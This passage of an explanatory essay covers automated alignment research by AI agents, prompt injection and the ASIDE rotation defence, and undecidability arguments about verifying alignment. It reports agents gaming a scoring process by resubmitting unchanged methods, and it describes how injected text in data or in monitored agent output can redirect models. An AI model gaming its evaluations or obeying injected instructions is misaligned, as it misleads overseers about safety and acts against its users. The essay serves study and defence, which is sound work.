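Going from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they helped in almost every case when another AI tried to provoke the failure in conversation. These results show that better weights existed for the same architecture, so the original failures were at least partly due to the weights.

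But the improvements were far from complete. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. As a side effect, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The choice of models also limits what we can learn about architecture from the study. Chen and colleagues left out any model that scored below 5% on a relevant benchmark, because such a low score might reflect a missing ability rather than bad behaviour. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the cases most likely to involve an expressivity limit.

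Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. For each failure, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the safety researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but none of those attempts became a reported method.

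In a separate test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, it brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

All of this depends on measuring the failure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks, and a model might deceive people in ways that no benchmark covers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. Automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe. Changing the architecture would not fix this measurement failure.

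### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text it should only process, such as an email it has to summarise. Monitors are exposed too, because they read text written by the agents they check.

In a standard transformer, a word gets the same input vector whether it comes from the developer's instructions or from a stranger's email. The model has to infer each word's role from context, usually helped by special tokens that mark where each part begins and ends.

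Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending commands and data separately. On 8 December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this remedy doesn't work for language models. A model doesn't separate instructions from data, the agency said, because "there is only ever 'next token'". It concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

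The shared channel is part of the design, but the NCSC's conclusion is a prediction, not a theorem about all possible weights. Telling the two kinds of text apart is easy in principle. Suppose special tokens open and close each block of data, outsiders can't insert these tokens, and the opening and closing tokens strictly alternate. Then a position is inside data exactly when there have been more opening tokens than closing ones. Transformers can learn this sort of counting, and it tends to carry over to texts longer than those they were trained on.

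The harder part is using the data without obeying instructions in it. A summary has to depend on what the email says, including any requests in it, so a model can't ignore that text. Nobody appears to have proved that obeying such requests is unavoidable for any useful model, and a proof would need a precise definition of "obeying".

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture so that instructions and data are represented differently from the first layer onward. It splits the input vector of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). It leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no weights to learn, but the model needs ordinary fine-tuning to work with the new vectors.

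They tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, without any training against attacks. One test placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and gave a high score to models that followed it only in the first case. The rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard models with special marker tokens, with little change in usefulness. It also lowered the average success rate of attacks hidden in data:

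| Benchmark | Standard model | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, inputs similar to the training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other inputs | 45% | 36% |

Individual results differed widely from the averages. On the third test, the success rate fell from 47% to 8% for Qwen3 8B but barely changed for Llama 2 7B. Against attacks that the user typed in directly, the rotation cut success rates by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks and by 3 on another, and made no difference on the fourth.

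In a further experiment, Zverev and colleagues confirmed that the rotation itself helped. When they gave the planted instructions the unrotated vectors, the model followed them almost twice as often.

This does not prove that the standard architecture was incapable of the same behaviour, because a standard transformer with a few extra layers could use the marker tokens to find the data and apply the rotation itself. The standard models' internal vectors reliably separated instructions from data after several layers, but the models still followed many of the planted instructions. The rotation seems to make a good solution easier to find during training.

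The remedy is also incomplete. The surrounding software has to label every token correctly, and Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Attacks still succeeded more than a third of the time on the hardest of the four tests in the table, so the shared input vectors can't be the whole cause.

The Record quotes the NCSC's advice that prompt injection "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance", and that organisations should manage the remaining risk through careful design, construction and operation. This can mean limiting what a model may do. If software gives an email assistant no way to send messages, no text can make it send one, whatever the model's weights, but the assistant is also less useful.

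### What undecidability does and does not imply

Some researchers argue more generally that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) bases this argument on Rice's theorem of 1953. Under that theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

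To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever issue a forbidden command. For any harmless program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q and then issues the command. The new program is safe exactly when Q never stops. The checker could therefore always tell whether a harmless program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The theorem limits a checker that has to handle every program. It doesn't imply that any particular program misbehaves or can't be verified. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any sufficiently strong and consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. But that doesn't establish that a claim that a given model is safe is one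 of them.

Rice's theorem also concerns behaviour over unlimited inputs. A single-pass monitor always stops, and if it reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10^5000 possible inputs. Checking them all is infeasible in practice but possible in principle, so the question is decidable. The theorem becomes relevant when a model has unlimited external memory, because such a system can run any program.

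Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into the architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. They also want a guarantee that the model always stops, which a cap on the number of tokens already provides. The approach works for simple properties. For example, if software passes on only commands from an approved list, the system never issues any others, and proving this requires no knowledge of the weights. Honesty is much harder to guarantee this way, because nobody knows how to write it as a rule that software can check.
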